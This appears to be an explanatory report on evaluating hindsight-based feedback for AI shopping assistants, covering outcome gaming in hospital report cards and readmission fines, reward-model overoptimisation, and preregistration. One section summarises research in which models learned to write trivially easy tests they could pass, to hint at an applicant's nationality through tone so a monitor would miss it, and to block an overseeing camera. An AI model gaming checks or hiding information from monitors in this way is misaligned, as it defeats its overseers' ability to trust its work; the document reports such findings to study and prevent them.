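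According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, avoiding high-risk patients is the most consistently documented side effect of publishing surgical results. In one survey it describes, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome the state didn't publish.

The evidence that patients were harmed overall is weaker than the evidence that surgeons became choosier. The rise in deaths among all heart-attack patients was statistically marginal with one starting date and not significant with the other. Only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had had a heart attack, so the study provides little evidence about the rest.

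It is also unclear how the sickest patients came to harm. In the main analysis, they were about as likely as before to get bypass surgery, but their use of angioplasty, another way to open blocked arteries, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. That drop seems too small to explain by itself why 2 more in 100 went back to hospital with heart failure. Treatment also became slower. The share of the sickest patients who had a catheterisation, a test that often leads to angioplasty or surgery, within a day of arriving fell by about 2.3 points. Dranove and colleagues blame the delays and the less effective treatments that replaced surgery and angioplasty, and think that hospitals probably changed their care in other ways that the records didn't show. They may be right, but they didn't measure how much harm each change did.

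Results from other studies are mixed. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a reporting scheme in Cleveland where mortality fell no faster than in the rest of the state. *Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* reports that patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood were less likely to get a mechanical pump, and more likely to die in hospital, in states that published results. Among those who had also had a heart attack, pumps were again less common in those states, but the difference in deaths was not significant.

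The report cards also had a real benefit. Sicker heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues measured only the first few years, and they caution that the long-run effect could be positive.

California and Wisconsin published death rates for everyone with a given illness, not just for those who had a given operation. A hospital can't improve this figure by refusing to operate on people who need surgery. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that these schemes changed who got treatment, and heart-failure readmissions in the two states fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. The schemes relied on cruder data and may have had little influence, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, it is a good reason to reward a shopping assistant on the outcomes of everyone who asked for help,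 including those who bought nothing.

### Hospital readmissions

In 2012, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began fining hospitals if too many of their patients were readmitted within 30 days. Readmissions were common. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* gives median hospital rates of 22.9% for heart failure and 17.5% for pneumonia between July 2009 and June 2012.

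A hospital can reduce its readmissions by treating patients better or by being slower to readmit them. A patient who dies at home is never readmitted, so the obvious check is to count deaths as well. Researchers have disagreed about the result.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* tracks monthly trends in readmissions and deaths. For pneumonia, readmissions were steady until the government announced the programme, then fell by 0.052 percentage points a month. Once the fines began, they fell more slowly, by 0.014 points a month. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge were rising by 0.005 points a month before the announcement, and this trend didn't change significantly afterwards.

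Comparing only the death rates before and after the programme would be misleading. The death rate after discharge was already rising by 0.005 points a month, so it would have risen by 0.3 points in five years without the programme. The death rate in hospital was falling by 0.010 points a month, so some patients may have died at home instead of in hospital because they were discharged earlier. To find out whether a policy causes deaths, researchers need to add the two rates together and compare the trend in the total before the policy with the trend after it.

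Heart failure is the more worrying case. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,263 hospitals. Mortality after discharge fell for heart attacks and was stable for pneumonia, but it rose among white patients with heart failure, and the trend among black patients with heart failure was not detectably different.

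*Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality* describes the debate about harm as ongoing, and adds that readmissions fell by less than the programme's designers had hoped. No hospital was randomly assigned to face the fines, so anything else that changed for heart-failure patients in those years could also explain the deaths. The fall in readmissions is well established, but it remains unclear whether it led to more deaths.

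A better measure would have reduced the need to tell real gains from gaming. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* compares two ways of judging 204 hospitals. One counts patients who returned within seven days, and the other counts those who returned or died in hospital. The first leaves out 15,445 of the 344,565 admissions because the patient died and could not return. When the researchers included these deaths, the estimated variance between hospitals was four times as large, so readmissions alone had missed much of the difference in how patients fared.

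The television shop has the same problem if it counts returned sets. A customer who is too fed up to return his television looks like a success. The shop could instead count as a failure anyone who returned the set, kept an unsuitable one or gave up on the shop.

### Can a model game a result that a program checks?

Hospitals that turn patients away may be gaming the measure deliberately. Language models can learn similar strategies through training alone, even when a program checks the result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, showed this in three artificial tasks.

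In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the problem is to recognise isosceles triangles and every test uses one, a program that always answers "True" gets full marks. The model's reward rose during training, but its code did badly on separate tests that the researchers had kept back.

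Each of those tests could be correct, so fact-checking them individually would not have revealed that the model had steered the task towards an easy goal.

In the second task, the model decided on loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

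The trained model's summaries never named a nationality but conveyed it through their tone. When a Welsh teacher earned slightly more than she spent, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasized how little money she had left. Such sentences could pass any ordinary review, but the researchers detected the trick by checking whether changing the nationality changed the decisions. A shop could similarly test its assistant on pairs of customers who differ only in something that shouldn't affect the advice.

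The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The model is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the game. If the model blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data the Google team released for a version trained with PPO. After ordinary training, the model blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time.

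These experiments show that models can learn to game checkable results, but not how often they do so in practice. The researchers designed each task to contain a loophole. They also told the coding model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that it would have room to improve, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what the model learned.

### The case for foresight

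Farquhar and colleagues think developers should reward an action because it looks wise in advance, without waiting to see how it turns out, which is an awkward conclusion for hindsight feedback.

Their argument rests on a distinction between gaming that takes one step and gaming that takes several. Flattering a user takes one. Writing easy tests and then passing them takes two, and the easy tests are worth writing only because of the reward that comes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for everything that follows, so it can discover long plans whose individual steps all look harmless. At step *i* of *T*, it favours the action that maximises the expected value of

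$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, gives each action credit only for its own step:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model and can look as far ahead as it likes, but its estimate must not depend on what actually happens. A model trained this way gets no extra reward for steps that set up a later trick, unless the overseer approves of those steps.

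In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed agents that take the actions an overseer would approve of. Later researchers trained models on ratings of each step of the models' reasoning, a method called process supervision. According to Farquhar and colleagues, rating the steps isn't enough to prevent gaming if training still passes credit back from the final result. Their ordinary models got the same step ratings as the MONA models and still gamed the task.

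With MONA, the gaming disappeared in all three tasks. The coding model earned a lower reward than the ordinary one but did better on held-out tests. The loan model ignored nationality and made about the best decisions possible without it. In Heath's check of the released data, the Camera Dropbox model never blocked the camera and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

But MONA can miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took one of its moves for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have rewarded it. They prove that MONA would find the best possible strategy if the overseer had perfect foresight. They also prove that it does at least as well as an expert whose future results the overseer can estimate correctly, but real overseers fall short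 of both conditions.

In another experiment, which bears directly on simulated hindsight, the researchers kept training the loan model one step at a time but changed the source of approval. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the score of that decision became the reward for the summary. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because doing so now influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly cite this result against Liang and colleagues' method, as a concrete way hindsight feedback can fail.

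Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case against rewarding outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed and imperfect measure of outcomes will do much worse than one that acts at random. Designers could prevent this by supplying more information about what they want, but the amount needed is impractical. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount also prevents it and gives good results.

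### What proponents of hindsight can answer

Marklund and colleagues' argument also applies to feedback given without hindsight. Their definition of an outcome-based objective includes a reward model that scores whole conversations using people's choices, which is how developers often use approval. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan to raise its score. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about very capable systems, whichever kind of feedback they get, but it is little help in predicting how two shopping assistants with 8 billion parameters will compare.

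The experiment with the frozen loan model is a stronger objection, but its setup differs from Liang and colleagues' shop. The frozen copy read the model's summary, so the summary could influence it directly, whereas Liang and colleagues' world model doesn't receive the conversation. The simulated customer does receive it, and chooses what to buy because of it, so an assistant could still learn to steer customers towards needs that are easy to meet.

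MONA also doesn't solve the problem that hindsight feedback is meant to solve. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a model from flattering people, because flattery earns its reward in a single step. Telling the man that the $953 television plays 3D films is also a single step, and an overseer who doesn't know the specifications would approve of it, however little credit the assistant gets for later events.

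Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future models whose plans people can't evaluate. For current systems, they advise developers to rely on better monitoring instead.

Good foresight may also be hard to supply. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. In his best run, the model never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have improved the model's performance, but it might also have brought the gaming back. A model that rarely manages to push a box into the hole has had little opportunity to learn to cheat, so the lack of camera blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

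Information from one approach can be used in the other. A shop could use last year's recorded outcomes to teach its raters which kinds of advice tend to go wrong, then have them judge this year's answers before anyone acts on them. The raters would learn from other customers' outcomes, but the assistant's reward would not depend on the consequences of its own answers. Nobody seems to have tested this against ordinary hindsight feedback.

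The five-way comparison of raters described earlier would help show how much benefit developers would lose by not rewarding outcomes. Its informed-approval group, whose raters see the specifications but no outcome, is close to what Farquhar and colleagues recommend. If an assistant trained on that group's ratings serves customers as well as one trained on informed hindsight, developers have no reason to accept the extra risks of rewarding outcomes. If hindsight does much better, they have to weigh the benefit against those risks, which probably grow with task length and model ability.

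### What happens when the training gets stronger?

Gaming tends to get worse with more training, so researchers can detect it by comparing versions of the assistant saved at several stages. They test each version on real users and plot the training measure and the held-out measure side by side. If both keep rising, the gain is probably real so far. If the training measure rises while the held-out measure falls, the assistant has started to exploit the reward.

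In the standard study of this pattern, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters because they needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

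They measured the strength of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how different the trained model's answers are from the original model's. One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. For this method, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

The number *a* shows how quickly the score rises at first, and *b* shows how quickly exploitation eats into the gain. Suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, and that the training measure rises by one point whenever *d* does:

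| *d* | Training measure | Held-out measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

The held-out measure peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, which is 5 here. It falls back to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, or 10, and beyond that users would be better off with the original model. The training measure never shows that the peak is near or has passed. A trial of a single version can't show this either, because a score of 2.1 could come from a version that should train for longer or from one that has already trained for too long.

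The numbers are only for illustration. Picking the best of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a *d* of about 3.2, so the peaks they saw with this method came earlier. For reinforcement learning the curve was *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

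A growing gap between the two measures doesn't by itself prove gaming, because selecting for high reward also selects for errors that happen to raise the reward, as with the shop's checkpoints. When the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, only half of any rise in the reward is real. But Gao and colleagues show that the true value still keeps rising in this case, only more slowly than the reward. A fall in the held-out measure is therefore much stronger evidence of exploitation than a growing gap.

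The curve also affects how researchers should compare training methods. Suppose hindsight training follows *d*(1 − 0.1*d*) and approval training follows *d*(0.8 − 0.05*d*). At *d* = 3, hindsight leads 2.1 to 1.95. At *d* = 5 it trails 2.5 to 2.75, and at *d* = 8 it trails 1.6 to 3.2. With other numbers, hindsight could start behind and finish ahead. A gain at one level of training therefore doesn't guarantee a gain at another, so researchers should compare the methods at several levels, including the one the developer plans to release.

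Matching the two assistants on *d* alone is also not enough. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* sampling does for the same improvement. Two assistants that have drifted equally far may therefore have exploited their rewards to very different degrees. In their experiments, the usual penalty for drifting had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the score a model could reach at a given *d*.

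How far it is safe to go depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule in which the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, or *d*². Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation can't add to the gain and may reduce it. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

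This is moderately good news for hindsight ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Suppose a shop has a million immediate ratings but only 1,000 hindsight ones. Log *M* is 13.8 for the immediate ratings and 6.9 for the hindsight ones, so by this rule the smaller set could still support about 71% as large a gain on its own measure. But the shop would have to stop training on the hindsight ratings at about half the KL divergence. If it trained both assistants to the same KL divergence, the hindsight-trained one might look worse only because it had trained for too long. The rule describes large samples, and 1,000 ratings may be too few. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

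Both studies are limited because the large reward model produced the training labels and also judged the results. The experiments therefore measure how far a small model's scores can stray from those of a rater who is correct by definition. They don't cover the case in which the rater is wrong. If the rater were the man with the $953 television, his star ratings would count as the truth, and the plot would show steady improvement as the assistant got better at deceiving him. The held-out curve has to show a real outcome, such as whether the television plays 3D films, to detect the problem that hindsight feedback is supposed to fix.

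Utility rose during Liang and colleagues' hindsight training, which is encouraging, but their utility score was not independent of the reward, and they observed the rise only over the amount of training they ran.

Running trials with people at every level would be expensive. For best-of-*n* sampling, a developer can run fewer trials by using the shape of the curve. Dividing the held-out gain by *d* gives *a* − *bd*, a straight line, so two trials are enough to estimate *a* and *b*. For example, gains of 2.1 at *d* = 3 and 2.5 at *d* = 5, divided by *d*, give 0.7 and 0.5. The line falls by 0.1 for each unit of *d*, so *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 1, and the predicted peak is at *d* = 5. The estimate is sensitive to noise. If the first gain were 2.3 instead of 2.1, the predicted peak would be at 4.4, and if it were 1.9, at 6.3. A third trial, at a higher level than the developer intends to use, would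 test the prediction. Gao and colleagues similarly chose their formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then checked it on 60,000.

If the developer uses the plot to choose which version to release, it needs a fresh measure for the final trial. It should also repeat the plot when it moves to a more capable model. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same *d*, which suggests that size alone may not make exploitation worse. But those models wrote a single answer to each prompt, so they could not use one step to set up a way of gaming the measure in the next.

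## What should be fixed before the results are seen?

Testing an assistant at several strengths, on several measures and at several dates makes gaming easier to detect. It also gives researchers many results to choose from, and some will favour hindsight by chance even if it has no effect. Researchers should therefore preregister the trial by publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before they see any results. The record should name one main comparison, one main outcome and the result that would count against hindsight.

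Preregistration makes it hard to switch unnoticed to a more flattering analysis, but it can't improve a bad measure or an unfair comparison.

### How chance produces a benefit

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a shop's two assistants are equally good, and the shop compares them in 20 ways that are independent of one another. The chance of at least one significant difference is

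$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the shop announces only differences that favour hindsight, the chance is still about 40%. The announcement would be true, and nobody outside the shop would know about the other 19 comparisons.

The real chance of a false positive is usually below 64% because most measures overlap. For example, a customer who returns a television also tends to give it a bad rating. Testing one measure repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. A shop that tests for a difference after each 20% of its customers, and stops as soon as it finds one, will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

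A stricter threshold can compensate for running many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each of 20 tests and keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. The trial then needs about 1.9 times as many people for the same power, so choosing a single main outcome allows a smaller trial. Either way, readers need to know how many tests the researchers planned, which they can find in the trial's registration. They can also search a registry for trials whose results never appeared.

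A shop could still register five-star ratings as its main outcome, follow the plan exactly and end up with an assistant that lies about televisions. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, likewise warn about measures that are poor proxies for real success. Registration also achieves little if nobody checks the paper against it. Collins, in *the preregistration halo*, discusses a paper in which all the confirmatory tests were described as preregistered, although the registration didn't mention the analysis behind the claim in the paper's title. The reviewers apparently hadn't compared the two documents.

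### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
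| Registered in advance | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The early trial that found harm was the one of encainide and flecainide, the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

Among the later trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented one of these measures as the main result. Between 48% and 56% of the later trials could then have reported a benefit, close to the earlier rate of 57%. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that showed a benefit on their main outcome.

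The comparison is suggestive, but other things changed besides registration. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had become more closely involved in running the trials, and regulators were approving fewer new heart drugs. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that weaker drugs explain the fall, because nearly all the trials tested treatments researchers had already studied. They also found that similar shares of earlier and later trials used a placebo.

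Deaths are a useful check because researchers can't redefine death after seeing the results. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later ones. These numbers are too small to show a clear change, and earlier researchers could still choose whether to report deaths. But something besides flexible outcomes may have contributed to the difference between the earlier and later trials.

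Benefits are also fairly uncommon in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports them in 33 of 120 (28%), so the 57% looks unusually high and the 8% unusually low. Kaplan and Irvin do not conclude that registration caused the difference. All the trials began registering at about the same time, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed.

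### Choices peculiar to training studies

Drug researchers usually test a finished drug, but researchers who study a training method also decide how to train the model they test. Each decision adds another way to get a favorable result by chance.

| Choice | How it could create a false benefit | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Testing many and reporting the best | The rule for choosing one |
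| Random seed | Repeating the training until a run does well | The number of runs, all of which count |
| Prompts | Keeping the kinds of product where hindsight did well | How to select the customers and products |
| Strength of optimisation | Reporting the one level at which hindsight leads | The levels, and which is the main one |
| Rater model | Changing the rater after seeing the results | Its exact version and instructions |
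| Horizon of hindsight | Trying a week, a month and a quarter, then keeping the best | The date of the report used in training |
| Exclusions | Dropping customers whose results look odd | Rules that don't depend on the group or the outcome |
| Stopping | Ending the trial during a lucky week | The final date and any earlier looks |

With only two reasonable options for each choice, there are 256 versions of the trial. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Depending on the choices made, language models appeared to have a strong bias, no bias, or the reverse of the usual bias.

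Random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training, need special attention because changing one seems harmless. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 in accuracy over five seeds on one language task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Reporting only the best of five such runs would typically overstate the method's average accuracy by about 5 points. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), one setting preserved every task in a robot model's first run, but the model lost two tasks when the researchers changed the seed.

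The error bars in many papers don't include the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted. More runs are one solution, but making the training process steadier can take less compute. In a comparison described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a steadier process cut the number of seeds needed to support the same claim from 56 to about 7.

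Researchers can't sensibly fix every detail before training, so Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the test data and the measure of success. After training but before testing, they add the finished model, its seeds and settings, any changes of plan, and whether they have already seen the test data. The shop could do the same, completing the second stage just before any customer in the trial talks to an assistant.

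### Does preregistration suit machine learning?

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for bringing the practice to research on language technology. Hofman and colleagues give an example of what it could prevent. A model that predicts whether a social media post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts are. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result and forget the second.

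Workshops at the NeurIPS conference tried a stricter version of preregistration in 2020 and 2021. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, researchers submitted a plan without results, reviewers judged the plan, and the researchers ran the experiments after acceptance. Other sciences call this a registered report. The field rewards researchers for beating the best existing score, according to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, so they leave out failures and other groups unknowingly repeat them. A registered report gives a negative result the same chance of publication as a positive one, but it needs reviewers at the planning stage, while anyone can preregister a study alone. The workshops led to published papers, although in 2026 Vaccaro was still urging conferences to encourage preregistration.

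The main objection to fixing plans in advance is that exploratory work needs freedom. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) cite a study in which a multilingual model's transfer from one language to another worked best when the languages had similar structures. It is hard to see how the researchers could have known beforehand to look for this.

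The usual reply is that researchers can explore freely as long as they label the results exploratory and then test them on new data. If the shop notices that hindsight-based feedback seems to help mainly first-time buyers, it can report this as an unexpected finding, register it as a prediction and test it on the next few thousand customers.

Søgaard and colleagues raise two harder problems. If registration becomes prestigious, supervisors may steer students towards safe questions. Researchers can also explore in private and then register what they found as if they had predicted it. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. They could lie about this too, but they would leave a public record that others might later contradict.

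Vaccaro rejects another objection, that registration is pointless when AI experiments are so cheap to repeat, arguing that the low cost makes it easier to search for a version that works. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because it lets other people reproduce the final version but doesn't show them how many versions came before it.

Researchers who fill in a registration form also need to understand why it matters. Hofman and colleagues had six doctoral students fill one in before predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three of the students described steps that involved going back to the test data. The sessions were short and the sample was tiny, but the students were training to be researchers in the field.

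Søgaard and colleagues suggest requiring registration only where mistakes could do serious harm, which seems right for hindsight feedback. Researchers can experiment freely with small models and simulated shoppers if they later disclose what they tried, but a year-long trial that affects how people spend their money should have a registered plan.

### Have recent AI studies kept to their plans?

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing the planned and actual analyses. The plan excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores from one kind of evaluation came from a pilot. The plan also excluded empty answers, but the researchers gave GPT-5.2's empty answers an omission score of 4, and the hypothesis required only a median above 0.5. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2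 did not (p = 0.08). Without the registration, readers would have had no reason to ask about the empty answers.

Other changes were less serious. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a trial that had 517 people instead of the planned 402 and did not adjust for education because the data were missing. The researchers kept all the planned comparisons of progress and labelled the additional ones exploratory. Dropout was especially high in one group, a more serious weakness that registration can't fix.

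*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) registered three attention checks, which screened out eight people. It later excluded 28 of the remaining 600 for practical reasons. Eleven of the 28 had no human partner to talk to, which wouldn't happen to people assigned to an AI adviser. A registration should therefore cover technical failures as well as inattentive participants.

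The timing of a plan also matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers registered the design before the trial started and the detailed analysis after it started, but before they knew which group was which. This protects the comparison almost as well as registering the analysis before the start, because they couldn't have chosen an analysis to favour the chatbots.

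Researchers differ on how much a departure from the plan should weaken a study's claims. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) set a rule in its plan that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only", and applied it to its fourth study. *Frontier Lag* (2026) replaced the AI model it had planned to use to classify papers, partly to save money, then checked the replacement against other models. The second approach seems more sensible for a long trial, where something nearly always goes wrong, as long as the researchers also report the planned analysis wherever they can.

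All these researchers disclosed their changes, so the examples can't show how often others hide them. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how models learn and lose rules during training, went further by registering seven results that would refute its hypotheses, two of which occurred. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* froze its pass criteria before training and reported which ones were not met.

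### A model registration

The shop could register a trial like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Customers gain more with assistants trained on informed hindsight than with assistants trained on informed approval |
| Arms | These two for the main comparison, with the approval, hindsight, shuffled-hindsight and original assistants as smaller extra groups |
| Main real outcome | What the television is worth to the customer minus everything the customer spent on it. A set that doesn't meet the customer's needs counts as worth nothing, and buying nothing counts as zero |
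| Held-out measure | Before the conversation, customers write down their needs and what a suitable set is worth to them. An outside team later checks purchases against these forms. Nobody uses the checks in training or in choosing a checkpoint |
| Follow-up | Twelve months after assignment. The reports used in training came after one month |
| Size | 16 training runs of each main method, with 500 customers per run |
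| Smallest effect that matters | $20 per customer |
| Analysis | Average the outcomes for each run, then compare the two sets of 16 averages. Include everyone assigned, and give worst-case bounds for missing customers |
| Gaming checks | Customers sent elsewhere, extra charges, and results at three strengths of training |
| Counts against hindsight | The whole 95% confidence interval lies below $20 |

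The $20 is the smallest gain for which this shop would accept the cost and delay of collecting hindsight reports. The shop has to choose this figure before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be tempted to call whatever it found worthwhile.

Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of $250 between customers and $10 between training runs. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{10^2}{16}+\frac{250^2}{8{,}000}\right)} \approx \$5.30$$

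The confidence interval would extend a little over $10 on each side of the estimate. But if the runs varied by $30, the interval would extend about $22 on each side, and even an estimate of zero couldn't rule out a $20 benefit. The registration can therefore include a rule for adding runs if a pilot shows more variation than expected. Vaccaro's template allows such staged plans if researchers write the rule beforehand.

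Results from the extra groups can also be evidence against hindsight, even if the main comparison succeeds. The shop should therefore record in advance what it will conclude if, for example, customers do just as well with the shuffled-hindsight assistants.

### When is "no difference" a finding?

A non-significant result can mean that the treatment has no effect or that the studies were too small to detect one, as *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* points out about a cholesterol drug.

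An equivalence margin makes it possible to tell these apart. Researchers choose the largest difference that they would be willing to ignore, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. With a margin of $20 in either direction, the shop could draw these conclusions:

| Estimated advantage of hindsight | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | $25 to $45 | Hindsight brings a worthwhile benefit |
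| $20 | $10 to $30 | Hindsight helps, but perhaps not enough |
| $3 | −$7 to $13 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| −$35 | −$45 to −$25 | Hindsight does worse |
| $3 | −$46 to $52 | The trial can't tell |

The estimate is $3 in both results. A trial with only 200 customers per group would give the wider interval, even if all training runs were equally good. Neither result is significant, but only the one with the narrower interval is evidence that the shop can do without hindsight.

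Suppose the true advantage is $5, as in the earlier example with the specification sheet. The larger trial would usually fail to detect it, but about 80% of the time it would show that any difference is smaller than $20, which is all the shop needs to know to decide.

The margin has to be narrow enough to be meaningful. In that same example, showing raters the specification sheet was worth $70 per customer, and with a margin of $75, even that would count as no difference. Medical researchers often use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority trial, to show that a treatment isn't worse by more than the margin. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 15 of 17 such trials succeeded. Showing that something is not much worse is easier than showing that it is better, especially when the researchers choose the margin.

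### Who should hold the data, and who should repeat the trial?

The developer has to train the assistants, but an outside team should hold the random assignments and the outcomes until the final analysis. Hofman and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in machine-learning competitions, where the organiser keeps the test answers secret and scores the teams' predictions. Before the trial, the developer should give the outside team a digital fingerprint of each assistant, so that nobody can replace one unnoticed.

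The outside team needs the right to publish whatever it finds. In the biology trial, the two funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, because of the ethical risks of the subject. A trial of shopping advice has no such risks, so the developer shouldn't be able to delay an unwelcome result. Customers' conversations may be private, but the team can publish anonymised outcomes and let approved researchers analyse the conversations on its own computers.

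Another group can rerun the analysis on the same data to find mistakes in the calculations. It can also retrain the assistants on the same ratings to learn how much the result depended on particular training runs. Only a new trial, with other customers and newly collected ratings, tests whether the benefit extends beyond one shop and one team's habits.

Such trials often find weaker results than the original studies. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the effects were about half as large. If the shop expects its effect to halve, a second trial needs four times as many customers to detect it.

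One failed repetition doesn't disprove the original result. The improvement in clicks in Meta's advertising trial had a p-value of 0.0296. Even if the true effect was the size that Meta measured, an identical trial would reach significance only about 59% of the time. A group repeating a trial should therefore register the smallest effect it considers important, and report both whether its result is significant and how closely its estimate agrees with the original.
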